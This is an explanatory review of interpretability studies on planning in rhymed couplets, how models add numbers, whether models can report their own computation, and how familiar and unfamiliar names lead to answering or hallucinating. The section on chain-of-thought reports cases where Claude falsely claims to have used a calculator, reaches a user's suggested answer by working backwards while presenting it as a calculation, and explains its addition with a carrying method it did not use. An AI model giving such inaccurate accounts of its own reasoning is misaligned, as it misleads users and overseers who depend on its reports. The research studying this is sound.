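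They collected first lines for ten rhyme sounds, such as "-ing" and "-ight". To change one rhyme into another, they recorded the model's activity at a chosen position and layer for 85 lines of each kind, and calculated a steering vector:

v = 1.5 × (average activity for the new rhyme − average activity for the old rhyme)

They added this vector at a single token near the end of the first line and let the model write the second line. Without steering, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, for example, followed a line about a bird's wing with one that began "Soaring above" and ended in "sing". When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes.

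To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, so that nothing indicated a couplet, and had the model complete what remained. A line that ends "enduring every" could finish with many words. If the model adds "trick" or another word in "-ick" more often than chance, the rest of the line must have made that rhyme more likely. All the models scored above chance, and the lines they had written under steering made the new rhyme more likely by about as much as ordinary lines did for the old one.

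This test can detect smaller amounts of preparation than Hanna and Ameisen's because, with the first line gone, only the wording of the second can supply the rhyme. But a shared subject could produce the same result without planning. Lines that end in "-ight" are often about the moon or the stars, so a second line on the same subject is likely to end in "night" or "light" even if the model never planned the ending. The steered lines partly answer this objection because their first lines came from a different rhyme, but an average over 85 lines may capture a typical subject along with the sound.

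The researchers also repeated the test of "a" and "an" with questions whose answers were nouns. In all 23 models, steering at the question mark towards a noun such as "heart" changed the answer and made "a" more common and "an" less common. This is compatible with the finding that small Qwen-3 models never write "an", because that experiment tested whether a model makes the right choice by itself, while this one tested whether an artificial push changes its choice. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that strengthening the noun features helped models that usually failed.

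### Reading the rhyme or planning it

For nearly all the models, Maar and colleagues' steering worked best on the last word of the first line. This is weaker evidence of planning than an effect at the newline. Suppose the first line ends in "fright" and the model attends to that word when it produces the rhyme. Changing the model's representation of "fright" into something like "fear" would change the rhyme, just as changing the word in the prompt would, even if the model had not selected a rhyme in advance.

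By contrast, the newline has no sound of its own. If changing the model's state there changes the rhyme, the model must have copied or computed something at that position and used it later. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the newline only in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined this question in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. It distinguishes information that a probe can read at a position from information that the model uses there. Ma and Rui first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the coming rhyme word, on average eight tokens after the newline. In the largest model of each family, the probes did far better at the newline than at the tokens after it. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based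 on word frequency.

They then tested whether the models use this information. They ran a model on two prompts with different rhymes, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". During the first, they replaced the state at one token with the state from the second. In one successful case, the line about fright continued "and hoped that someone would appear". This table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the state at all layers together:

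| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the newline. When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time, the last word mattered in the early layers but lost most of its influence around layer 30, where the newline took over. Replacing the newline's state at layer 33 redirected the rhyme in 63% of samples (95% confidence interval 48–78%). The interval is wide because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each, and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. With steering vectors, which they tested on more data, the rate at the newline was 85–95%.

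The researchers traced the takeover to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Three of these attend almost exclusively from the newline to the last word. Replacing the output of these three had almost no effect, but replacing the output of all five redirected 46% of the rhymes. A stricter test, which altered only what the heads had picked up from the last word, redirected 57%, or 90% of what the researchers got by replacing the entire state at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

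The step from the last word to the newline is also the first step in Claude's graph, where features on "it" activate rhyme features on the newline, so Gemma-3-27B is the closest match to Claude among these models. But Ma and Rui measured only whether the line ended in the other rhyme, and they counted any word with the right sound. Their result doesn't show that Gemma had selected a particular word, as Claude had with "rabbit".

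### The carrot couplet in a small Gemma model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot prompt to a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They used sparse autoencoder features and required a planning feature to pass two tests:

- Its output direction must promote a word that the model will write later.
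- Suppressing it earlier in the text must change the next token and at least one other token before the planned word, and must remove the planned word from the output.

No feature or group of features passed both tests at any point in the line. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step, where features for sounds combined with features for compulsion, which respond to phrases such as "had to grab". This is almost exactly the improvisation Lindsey and colleagues had predicted for Claude.

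The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma after the list's name, several tokens before it needed the number. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket, leave out the sorting rule and fail the task. Nainani and colleagues could classify 24 of 60 tasks that the model had solved, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They found no clear rule for when the model planned and when it improvised.

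Their test is strict, and a negative result is reliable only if the features are the right ones. The autoencoders came from the base version of Gemma, while the model that wrote the couplet had been trained further to follow instructions. The result also comes from only one couplet. Still, the finding that the small model improvised is consistent with the other studies, none of which found a small model that relied on the newline.

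One apparent exception, reported in Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), did not hold up. The paper at first described a replication of Claude's planning site in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using cross-layer transcoders. In one experiment, the prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before the final rhyme. Jacopin suppressed the features for the expected rhyme and added a feature for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" was 46% when the feature was added at the last position and about 5 in 100 million when it was added anywhere else.

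This result resembles Claude's, but the last position comes immediately before the rhyme, so adding a feature that promotes "around" there can make the model say "around" without any plan. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin states that the newline is "causally inert" in both models and that only the sharp dependence on position replicated. A follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), thanks reviewers in its acknowledgements for comments on the structural bias of this kind of test. The objection doesn't apply to Claude, because the position that mattered there came before the whole line.

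Jacopin also reported that ordinary steering vectors never produced the intended rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, although they worked for Maar and colleagues in every model family they tested. The position where the vectors were added may explain this difference too. Jacopin added them just before the rhyme word, while Maar and colleagues added them at the end of the first line, where the model reads the sound to be rhymed.

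### Models, methods and definitions

Some of the disagreement comes from real differences between models. Ma and Rui applied the same test to every model, and only Gemma-3-27B used the newline. Maar and colleagues singled out the same model with a different method. Size alone can't be the reason, because Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters doesn't use the newline and Gemma 2 with 9 billion does. The way the models divide text into tokens can't be the reason either. Gemma-3 treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens while Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them and don't use the newline. Nobody has yet explained why these two models differ from the others.

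The choice of method matters most for backward planning. With Maar and colleagues' test, researchers can detect slight preparation but may mistake a shared subject for a plan. Hanna and Ameisen's test is less likely to lead to that mistake but more likely to miss a weak effect. Both groups studied Qwen-3, so they could settle part of the dispute by running each other's tests on the same couplets.

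Whether planning is a "universal mechanism" or something larger models seldom use depends mostly on how planning is defined. If a plan can be a rhyme sound that the model keeps available and uses later, nearly every model that rhymes has one. If it has to be a particular word that shapes the words before it, the evidence is limited to short phrases in Qwen-3, some programming tasks in Gemma and the couplets in Claude. The second definition is closer to what people usually mean by planning, and it is the one that makes the "rabbit" result surprising.

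A person planning a line of verse might try out several endings and compare the lines they would allow. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline, and it could switch to "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit". But the experiments don't show that it compared the two possible lines before it began to write. It may simply have had two associations, one stronger than the other.

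The other open question is how Claude rhymes in the half of its poems where the researchers found no planned word. Ma and Rui's method could help answer it because it doesn't depend on a transcoder having the right features. The experiment, which only Anthropic could run, would take two such poems with different rhymes and replace Claude's state at one newline with its state at the other. If the rhyme changed to match, the newline state would contain a plan, or at least a sound, that the transcoder had missed. If it didn't, Claude was probably improvising or looking back at the first line.

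## Arithmetic, and the model's account of its own working

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=" with 95 in one forward pass. Its attribution graph shows one path that estimates how large the answer is and another that finds its last digit, and the model combines the two results at the end. The graph has no step for carrying, unlike the method most people learn, which is to add the ones (6 + 9 = 15), write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

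### Features on a grid of 10,000 sums

Two-digit addition is convenient to study because researchers can try every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded how active each feature was at the equals sign. They drew the results as operand plots, which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had earlier used for neurons. An operand plot is a square with the first number along one side and the second along the other, and each point shows the feature's activity on that sum. The shape of the pattern shows what the feature responds to:

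- A feature for "one of the numbers is near 59" appears as a stripe.
- A feature for "the sum is near 92" appears as a diagonal band, because 92+0, 91+1, 90+2 and so on lie on a diagonal.
- A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" appears as a grid of dots, ten apart in both directions.

The labels in this study are more reliable than those in most of the others because the plot shows everything a feature does on these sums, whereas a feature's label on ordinary text is a guess from examples.

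### Two paths to 95

For 36 + 59, the magnitude path begins with features for the approximate size of each number, such as "add something near 57". These activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92". The labels are approximate, so they differ slightly from the true values of 59 and 95.

The last-digit path is exact. Features for a number ending in 9 activate an "add something ending in 9" feature. Together with the matching features for 6, that feature activates the "6 plus 9" lookup feature, which activates "the sum ends in 5". The researchers call "6 plus 9" a lookup feature because it works like one entry in a memorised single-digit addition table.

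Neither path determines the answer alone. The last-digit path narrows the sum to 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195, while the magnitude path narrows it to numbers near 92. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Together, the two paths activate a feature for "the sum ends in 95" and promote the output "95". Claude doesn't need to carry a 1, because the magnitude path estimates the sum from the numbers as a whole, which already separates 95 from 85.

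To see whether this holds beyond one sum, Ameisen and colleagues returned to the fixed weights between features. Interference makes these weights hard to interpret across all text, but most of the connections made sense when they kept only features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. Features for the separate numbers connected to lookup features, which connected to features for the sum. Almost no feature represented the full answer until the last layers.

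### Why one step is not enough

A feature that responded directly to "the sum is 5" would make the lookup features unnecessary, but no feature can do this in one step. Before the activation threshold, a feature's input is a sum of contributions. If f(a) is the contribution of the first number, g(b) that of the second and c a constant, then

input(a, b) = f(a) + g(b) + c

For two sums that equal 5, this gives

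input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = f(1) + g(4) + f(2) + g(3) + 2c = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

Suppose the threshold is 1. If the feature is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is more than 2, so at least one input on the right must be more than 1. The feature is therefore also active on 1+3, which equals 4, or on 2+4, which equals 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the "parallelogram constraint".

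A lookup feature avoids the problem because it responds to one pair of digits. If a 6 in the first number and a 9 in the second each contribute 1, and the threshold is 1.5, the feature is active only when both are present. A later feature for "the sum ends in 5" can then receive input from every pair that produces that ending.

The constraint applies to ordinary neurons as well as to transcoder features, so the need for a middle step isn't just a product of the method. (The argument doesn't cover some models, including Llama 3, whose neurons multiply two sums.) But the argument proves only that something must come between the two numbers and their sum, not that it has to be a table of digit pairs.

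### Removing one path at a time

The researchers tested the graph by setting groups of features to −1 times their normal activity in Claude itself. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the whole last-digit path and left the magnitude path mostly intact. When they suppressed the approximate features of either number, the magnitude path weakened and the last-digit path was unaffected. These results are good evidence that Claude has two separate paths.

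The new answers are harder to interpret. Claude confidently answered 98 with "ends in 6" suppressed, and it answered 91 with "ends in 9" suppressed. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the first answer, because 9 + 9 ends in 8, but it would have made the second answer 92. Ameisen and colleagues comment that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt".

They are right to be cautious. If the last digit had changed at random to one of the other nine, at least one of the two answers would have matched such an explanation about one time in five. There is also no clear reason why suppressing one digit should make the other count twice. Both answers kept the 9 in the tens place and lost the 5, as the graph predicts, and this result is more dependable.

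Suppressing the "6 plus 9" lookup feature spread the model's answer across about five neighbouring numbers, as expected if the model had only a rough estimate of the sum.

### The same feature in journal dates

Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active in many texts that contain no written sum. One was a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, from 1995. If a journal publishes one volume a year from 1960, volume 36 appears in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature was active at the point where the model had to predict the year. In the graph for that prediction, five features from the arithmetic graphs combined with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

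When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" lookup feature with the "9 plus 9" one, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence than the 98 in the plain sum, because the new feature specifies in advance that the last digit should be 8. The change also shows that Claude wasn't just reciting a memorised citation.

In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature was active where an observation had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. Claude predicted that it would end at minute 45. (A third example is less clear. The researchers describe a column of costs that rises by $8,970 at each step, but the last two steps in the table are $8,940.)

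The graphs don't show how Claude recognises that such a text calls for addition. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives a partial answer for other models, citing a finding by Cheng and colleagues that models first form an abstract representation of the operation in a word problem and then carry it out.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found similar reuse in Llama-3.1-8B, for quantities that go in cycles of 7, 12 or 24. When asked for the month six months after October, Llama uses its ordinary addition mechanism to get 10 + 6 = 16 and then converts 16 to April, rather than counting around a circle of twelve. The researchers isolated 28 neurons that carry out much of this computation.

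A sum can also be an intermediate step in a longer calculation. Claude completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, although the features for "4 + 5" promote the answer 9 by default. According to Lindsey and colleagues, features that recognise the type of expression make the model use the 9 in the multiplication instead of giving it as the answer. They describe the graph as only suggestive of a general strategy.

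### A bag of rules or a clock

Nikankin and colleagues had already found individual neurons that act as features of this kind in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two Llama 3 models. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range slightly more likely to be the model's answer. Other neurons respond to other properties of the numbers, and their combined effect makes 158 the most likely answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", something between a general algorithm and a memorised list of answers.

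Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched a simple rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. More rules applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they promoted the correct answer less strongly.

Claude's graph mostly matches the bag of heuristics, in which many neurons promote the answer independently. But Claude's features also form a chain, from the separate numbers through the lookup features to the sum.

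Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and found that the vector for a number a closely fits

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

The periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a matrix that places these nine values in the residual stream. Each cosine and sine pair is like the hand of a clock. On the clock with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so the hand is at 216 degrees for 36 (the position of 6) and at 324 degrees for 59 (the position of 9). Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, so the hand points to 5. On the clock with period 100, the same method gives 95.

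To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21. Using the model's real vector for the right number raised it by 8.34, and using a standard compression of that vector to nine dimensions raised it by 6.13. The helix's nine values therefore contain most of the information about the number that the model uses.

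Kantamneni and Tegmark admit that they could not isolate the step that turns the two helices into the helix for the sum. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

This requires multiplying a value for one number by a value for the other, which a neuron that only adds up its inputs can't do directly. Claude's graph has lookup features at the same point as this gap. The two accounts may therefore be compatible. The helix may describe how the model stores numbers, while the lookup features describe, piece by piece, how it combines them.

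Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the two groups probably described many of the same neurons in different ways. For example, a neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 4, 5 or 6 fits both a simple rule and a wave of period 10 that is cut off below a threshold. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the most important neurons in GPT-J with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

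The fit is incomplete, though, because Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude for numbers that start with certain digits, which waves of these periods can't describe. They also say that some of their less important features may be artifacts of an underlying periodic representation.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found yet another arrangement in a range of models, with separate groups of neurons producing the ones, tens and hundreds digits independently of one another.

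### Curves that a dictionary breaks up

In a joint post of August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and other researchers who use the method, at Anthropic and elsewhere, acknowledged that it may hide a helix because transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information, but not the arrangement of representations. A list of lookup features therefore doesn't show that 36 and 37 are neighbours, as they are on the continuous curve of a helix. The pattern is even harder to see in a graph for one prompt, because the curve appears only when researchers compare many numbers.

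*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and source code. It shows what researchers can gain by looking for curves in a model's internal representations. To predict a line break, the model needs the number of characters in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word, but it receives only tokens, which don't come with character counts.

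In the main example, lines hold up to 50 characters. The last line is 42 characters long after "also called", and the next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten more characters with its space and full stop. The word doesn't fit, so Claude predicts a line break. If the text is about tin instead, the next word fits and Claude writes it.

Using the attribution graph, the researchers found ten features for the position in the line. Each is active over a range of characters, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen further along the line. The researchers compare the features to place cells, brain cells that are active when an animal is in a particular location.

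The researchers then averaged Claude's internal vectors at each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten features lie along this curve, and the strengths of the two or three active at once indicate the positions in between. When they replaced the part of the vector for 42 characters with the average for another count, Claude changed its decision about whether to break the line.

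The curve lets the model compare two counts by rotation. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current position until it lines up, at a small offset, with the curve for the line width. Each head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is a certain distance from its end. Together, several heads with different offsets give a precise estimate of the space left. Describing this as a list of features would turn it into many separate interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax" on the explanation.

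Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. The researchers therefore predicted that inserting "@@" into the aluminium example would interfere with Claude's prediction of a line break. The heads did attend to the inserted "@@", and it disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

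The team still needed the features to make the discovery. They had first tried probes and interventions without them, but failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities. The geometric description came later and simplified the result.

A model may show a clear curve without depending on it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) repeated the line-breaking task with a different setup and found that counts from 20 to 150 fit a helix fairly well (R² = 0.69, where 1 is a perfect fit). Removing the helix had little effect on accuracy in that range, although errors grew on wider lines. For Claude's addition, Ameisen and colleagues leave the search for an underlying geometry to future work.

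### "Carried the 1"

When asked how it adds, Claude describes carrying, which is not part of either the lookup account or the clock account. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to answer 36+59 in one word, then asked how it got the answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. The researchers made an attribution graph for the "95" in this conversation and found the same features as in the short prompt, so Claude hadn't switched to carrying.

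The model's explanation is partly right, because the "6 plus 9" feature corresponds to adding the ones. The rest has no counterpart in the graph, though a graph can miss things. Some models have something like a carry. *Close enough?* (2026) cites work that traces off-by-one errors in long additions to noise in a hidden carry signal. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found an explicit carry in a small model trained on multiplication, and suggests that large models lack one because their training data didn't require them to learn it.

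Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Claude having learned the two skills in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the school method, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever mechanism produced correct sums. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the mechanism. Lindsey told Scientific American that people may not really know how they do sums in their heads either.

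A model also generates its explanation in later forward passes than its answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that these later passes may never use the representation that produced the answer, and could construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone. Reading more explanations can't settle whether this happened, because when an explanation leaves out a cause, the omission doesn't show whether the model used that cause.

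### A square root, a guess and a hint

Chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, is different because later passes can use it as input, so the written steps can be part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues examined three cases to see whether they were.

In the first example, Claude had to work out the square root of 0.64 as one step of a problem. The graph shows it finding the square root of 64, which is 8, and using that to write 0.8, so the written step matches the computation.

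In the second, Claude needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none. The graph shows no sign of a real calculation, so the researchers call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. They can't rule out that their method missed a calculation. Claude may also have made an informed guess, since cosines cluster near 1 and −1. For a random angle, the cosine is above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time.

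In the third example, the user asked for the same cosine but said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude would next multiply the cosine by 5. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for dividing by 5 lead to a feature for "4/5 is 0.8", and Claude writes 0.8 as the value of the cosine. It works backwards from a target, as it did with the planned rhyme "rabbit", but here it presents the result as a calculation.

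Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Claude away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the number in the hint, Claude's reasoning on the cosine problem always arrived at the answer the user suggested, while on the square root problem it always found the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This hint test is the most convincing part of the study because it doesn't depend on the transcoder.

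A plausible answer also doesn't show that Claude did the calculation. If the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so someone who checked Claude's 0.8 might have taken it for a rounded result.

The researchers describe the example as somewhat artificial, and they had a clear idea of what they would find. The graph also doesn't show why Claude attended to the hint.

### Whether models can report their own computation

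Later studies tested self-reports more directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the representation of a known concept to a model's internal activity and checked whether the model detected it. According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the concept in about 20% of trials, without any training for the task. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

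Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models. The models could often tell that something was unusual but not what it was. They then tended to name a common, concrete concept that the researchers had not added.

Training may help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe what activates the features of Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model then compared the descriptions with reference labels:

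| Model or method that described the features | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself, after training | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative, after training | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after training (better of two set-ups) | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 70.3 |
| Copying the label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to information about their own internals that an outside observer lacks. But in the Llama-3-8B result, a different model did just as well, probably because it represents concepts in much the same way. This points to a simpler explanation than privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly argues that a model's advantage over another in this kind of study is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense, because the first model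 works in its own representational space by construction, while the other must first learn to translate.

Tests of behaviour have given mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. Both improved a great deal, but each model could predict the other's behaviour just as well after training on the same data. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that some standard tests of whether a model can describe its internal states can be solved without access to those states.

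The same comparison would be useful for 36+59. Researchers could give another model only the question and the answer, and ask it to explain how Claude got 95. If it also described carrying the 1, which seems likely, Claude's explanation would contain only what an outsider could have supplied.

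## Unknown names and hallucination

A model that can't report how it added two numbers may still have some information about whether it knows a fact. When a user asks about an unfamiliar person, a model can decline to answer or hallucinate, which means presenting an invented answer as fact. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at one or the other by asking it which sport the basketball player Michael Jordan plays, and asking the same about "Michael Batkin", a person they had invented.

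A language model is first trained to continue all kinds of text, which rewards plausible guesses. When the researchers gave Claude the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside any dialogue, it continued with "pickleball", a reasonable guess because such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. Later training, which teaches the model to act as an assistant, discourages guessing. In a dialogue, Claude apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

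### Declining by default

The graph for the first word of the apology, "I", contains two competing paths. Features for sports promote naming a sport. A stronger path leads through "can't answer" features, which are active when an assistant questions the premise of a request or lacks the information to respond. These features get their input from two groups:

- Features that are active in almost any dialogue between a user and an assistant.
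- "Unknown name" features, which are activated by the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and by a general feature for first names.

The input from the dialogue features does not depend on the name Batkin. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude declines to answer by default in a dialogue, and that it also treats names as unfamiliar by default. Something must therefore switch off the features behind these defaults when Claude does know the answer.

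When a user asks Claude which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which are active for questions about people or things probably familiar to the model. Together with the Jordan features, they suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "Basketball". The researchers had expected features for a famous person to suppress the "unknown name" features, but had not expected general features that do this for many people and things.

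A graph for the Jordan question alone would have hidden most of this. Suppose that a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and gets an input of 3 from the dialogue features. On the Batkin question, it is active. On the Jordan question, the "known answer" features contribute −2.5, which leaves an input of 0.5, and the feature is off. Since a graph normally includes only active features, both the feature and the edges that suppressed it would be missing. (The numbers are invented.)

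The researchers found the suppression because they already had the "can't answer" features from the Batkin graph and could check what acted on them in the Jordan prompt. The method generally misses inactive features, so they compared two prompts that differ in one respect. They had to think of a suitable pair first, so this study relied more on a prior hypothesis than the study of rhymes did.

### Steering Claude both ways

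To test the circuit, the researchers changed one group of features at a time in Claude itself:

| Question | Change | Most likely next words |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I", the start of an apology (99.7%) |
| Batkin | "Known answer" at +5× | "Chess" (51%), "Tennis" (14%) |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" at −10× | "Chess" (39%) |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" at −20× | "Chess" (88%) |
| Jordan | None | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
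| Jordan | "Can't answer" at +20× | "I", the start of a refusal (54%), "Basketball" (34%) |
| Jordan | "Known answer" at −20× | Words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" (91%) |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" at +20× | "Basketball" (99%) |

All three interventions on the Batkin question made Claude hallucinate, with chess as the top answer each time. Chess was already the most likely sport before any intervention, with a probability of 0.01%, so the interventions seem to have removed an obstacle to a guess the model already tended toward.

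The last experiment in the table failed. According to the graph, activating the "unknown name" features should have activated the "can't answer" features and led to a refusal. Instead, the "can't answer" features stayed at about 8% of their level on the Batkin question, and the answer didn't change. Stronger steering broke the model before it produced a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues cite this result as a case where the graph may be mechanistically unfaithful.

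The failure also casts some doubt on the "unknown name" label. These features are active on surnames in general, and the researchers labeled them based on their place in the circuit. If part of the circuit is wrong, the features may represent something else, such as the presence of a surname. Suppressing them at −20× did make Claude name a sport for Batkin, but such a strong intervention is weak evidence about what they normally do.

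Most of the other experiments came out as predicted, but they needed intervention strengths far above the features' normal activity, as in several other case studies. They provide good evidence that these groups of features can push Claude towards answering or declining, but weaker evidence of how much of the original decision the groups account for.

### A paper that Karpathy didn't write

The Batkin hallucinations were artificial, so to study a natural one, the researchers asked Claude to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a member of their team, Claude replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

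The Batson graph resembles the Batkin graph. Features for dialogue and for unknown names activate the "can't answer" features, and none of the "known answer" features found earlier are active. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features at +5×, Claude called Batson a researcher with several papers but still declined to name one. At +15×, it described him as an American author and credited him with "The Batson Principle", a work on business ethics.

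On the Karpathy question, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude recognised the name and so began to answer without knowing any of his papers. Once it has written "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is", it has to give a title, and a famous one from the same field is a plausible guess.

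Suppressing the "known answer" features strongly enough did make Claude decline to answer, but it did not admit ignorance. It wrote that Karpathy had published many influential papers and that it needed to know which area the user meant. The same kind of suppression also stopped Claude from answering the Jordan question, which it could otherwise answer. The experiment therefore shows that these features influence whether Claude answers, but not that they detect whether it has the answer.

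The "known answer" features were at 28% of their level for Jordan on the Batkin question, which Claude declined, but they seem to have been at 16% or less on the Karpathy question, which it answered. If both figures use the same scale, these features can't by themselves explain why Claude answered one question and declined the other. The "unknown name" features may have mattered more, since they were fully active for Batkin and only slightly active for Karpathy.

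Claude may also have known more than its first answer suggests. In a longer published sample, probably from the model without intervention, it adds that other people were the main authors of the ImageNet paper, then names *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, a real paper by Karpathy and Li (2015). If that sample is from the unmodified model, Claude had a correct answer available but failed to retrieve it first, which would make the example less clearly a case of knowing a name without knowing the answer.

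The study supports the claim that familiarity with a name can make Claude more willing to answer, whether or not it can produce the right answer. Familiarity is often a useful guide, because a model that has read a lot about someone usually knows the basic facts about them. Lindsey and colleagues say it's unclear whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what Claude knows or just a guess based on the people and things in the question. They claim only that some hallucinations occur because the circuit misfires, so that a familiar name leads Claude to answer when it doesn't know the answer.

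A more direct test would keep the name fixed and vary the question. Researchers could ask Claude many questions about Jordan, some that it can answer and some that it can't, and compare how active the "known answer" features are. If they were equally active on both, they would be tracking the name.

### Known and unknown entities in Gemma

Four months before the Claude papers, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

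They then looked for sparse autoencoder features that separate the two groups at the last token of the name. Each feature got a score for each type of entity:

s = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

For example, a feature active on 90% of known films and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8 for films, the difference between the two. The researchers chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest, so it had to work for all of them. They found the "unknown entity" feature in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best features were in the middle layers. The "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men", and the "known" feature was active on the correct names.

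These labels are better supported than those in the Claude study because they come from tests on hundreds of entities and don't depend on a circuit diagram. But they have the same ambiguity, because sorting entities by whether the model knows facts about them also sorts them by how familiar they are.

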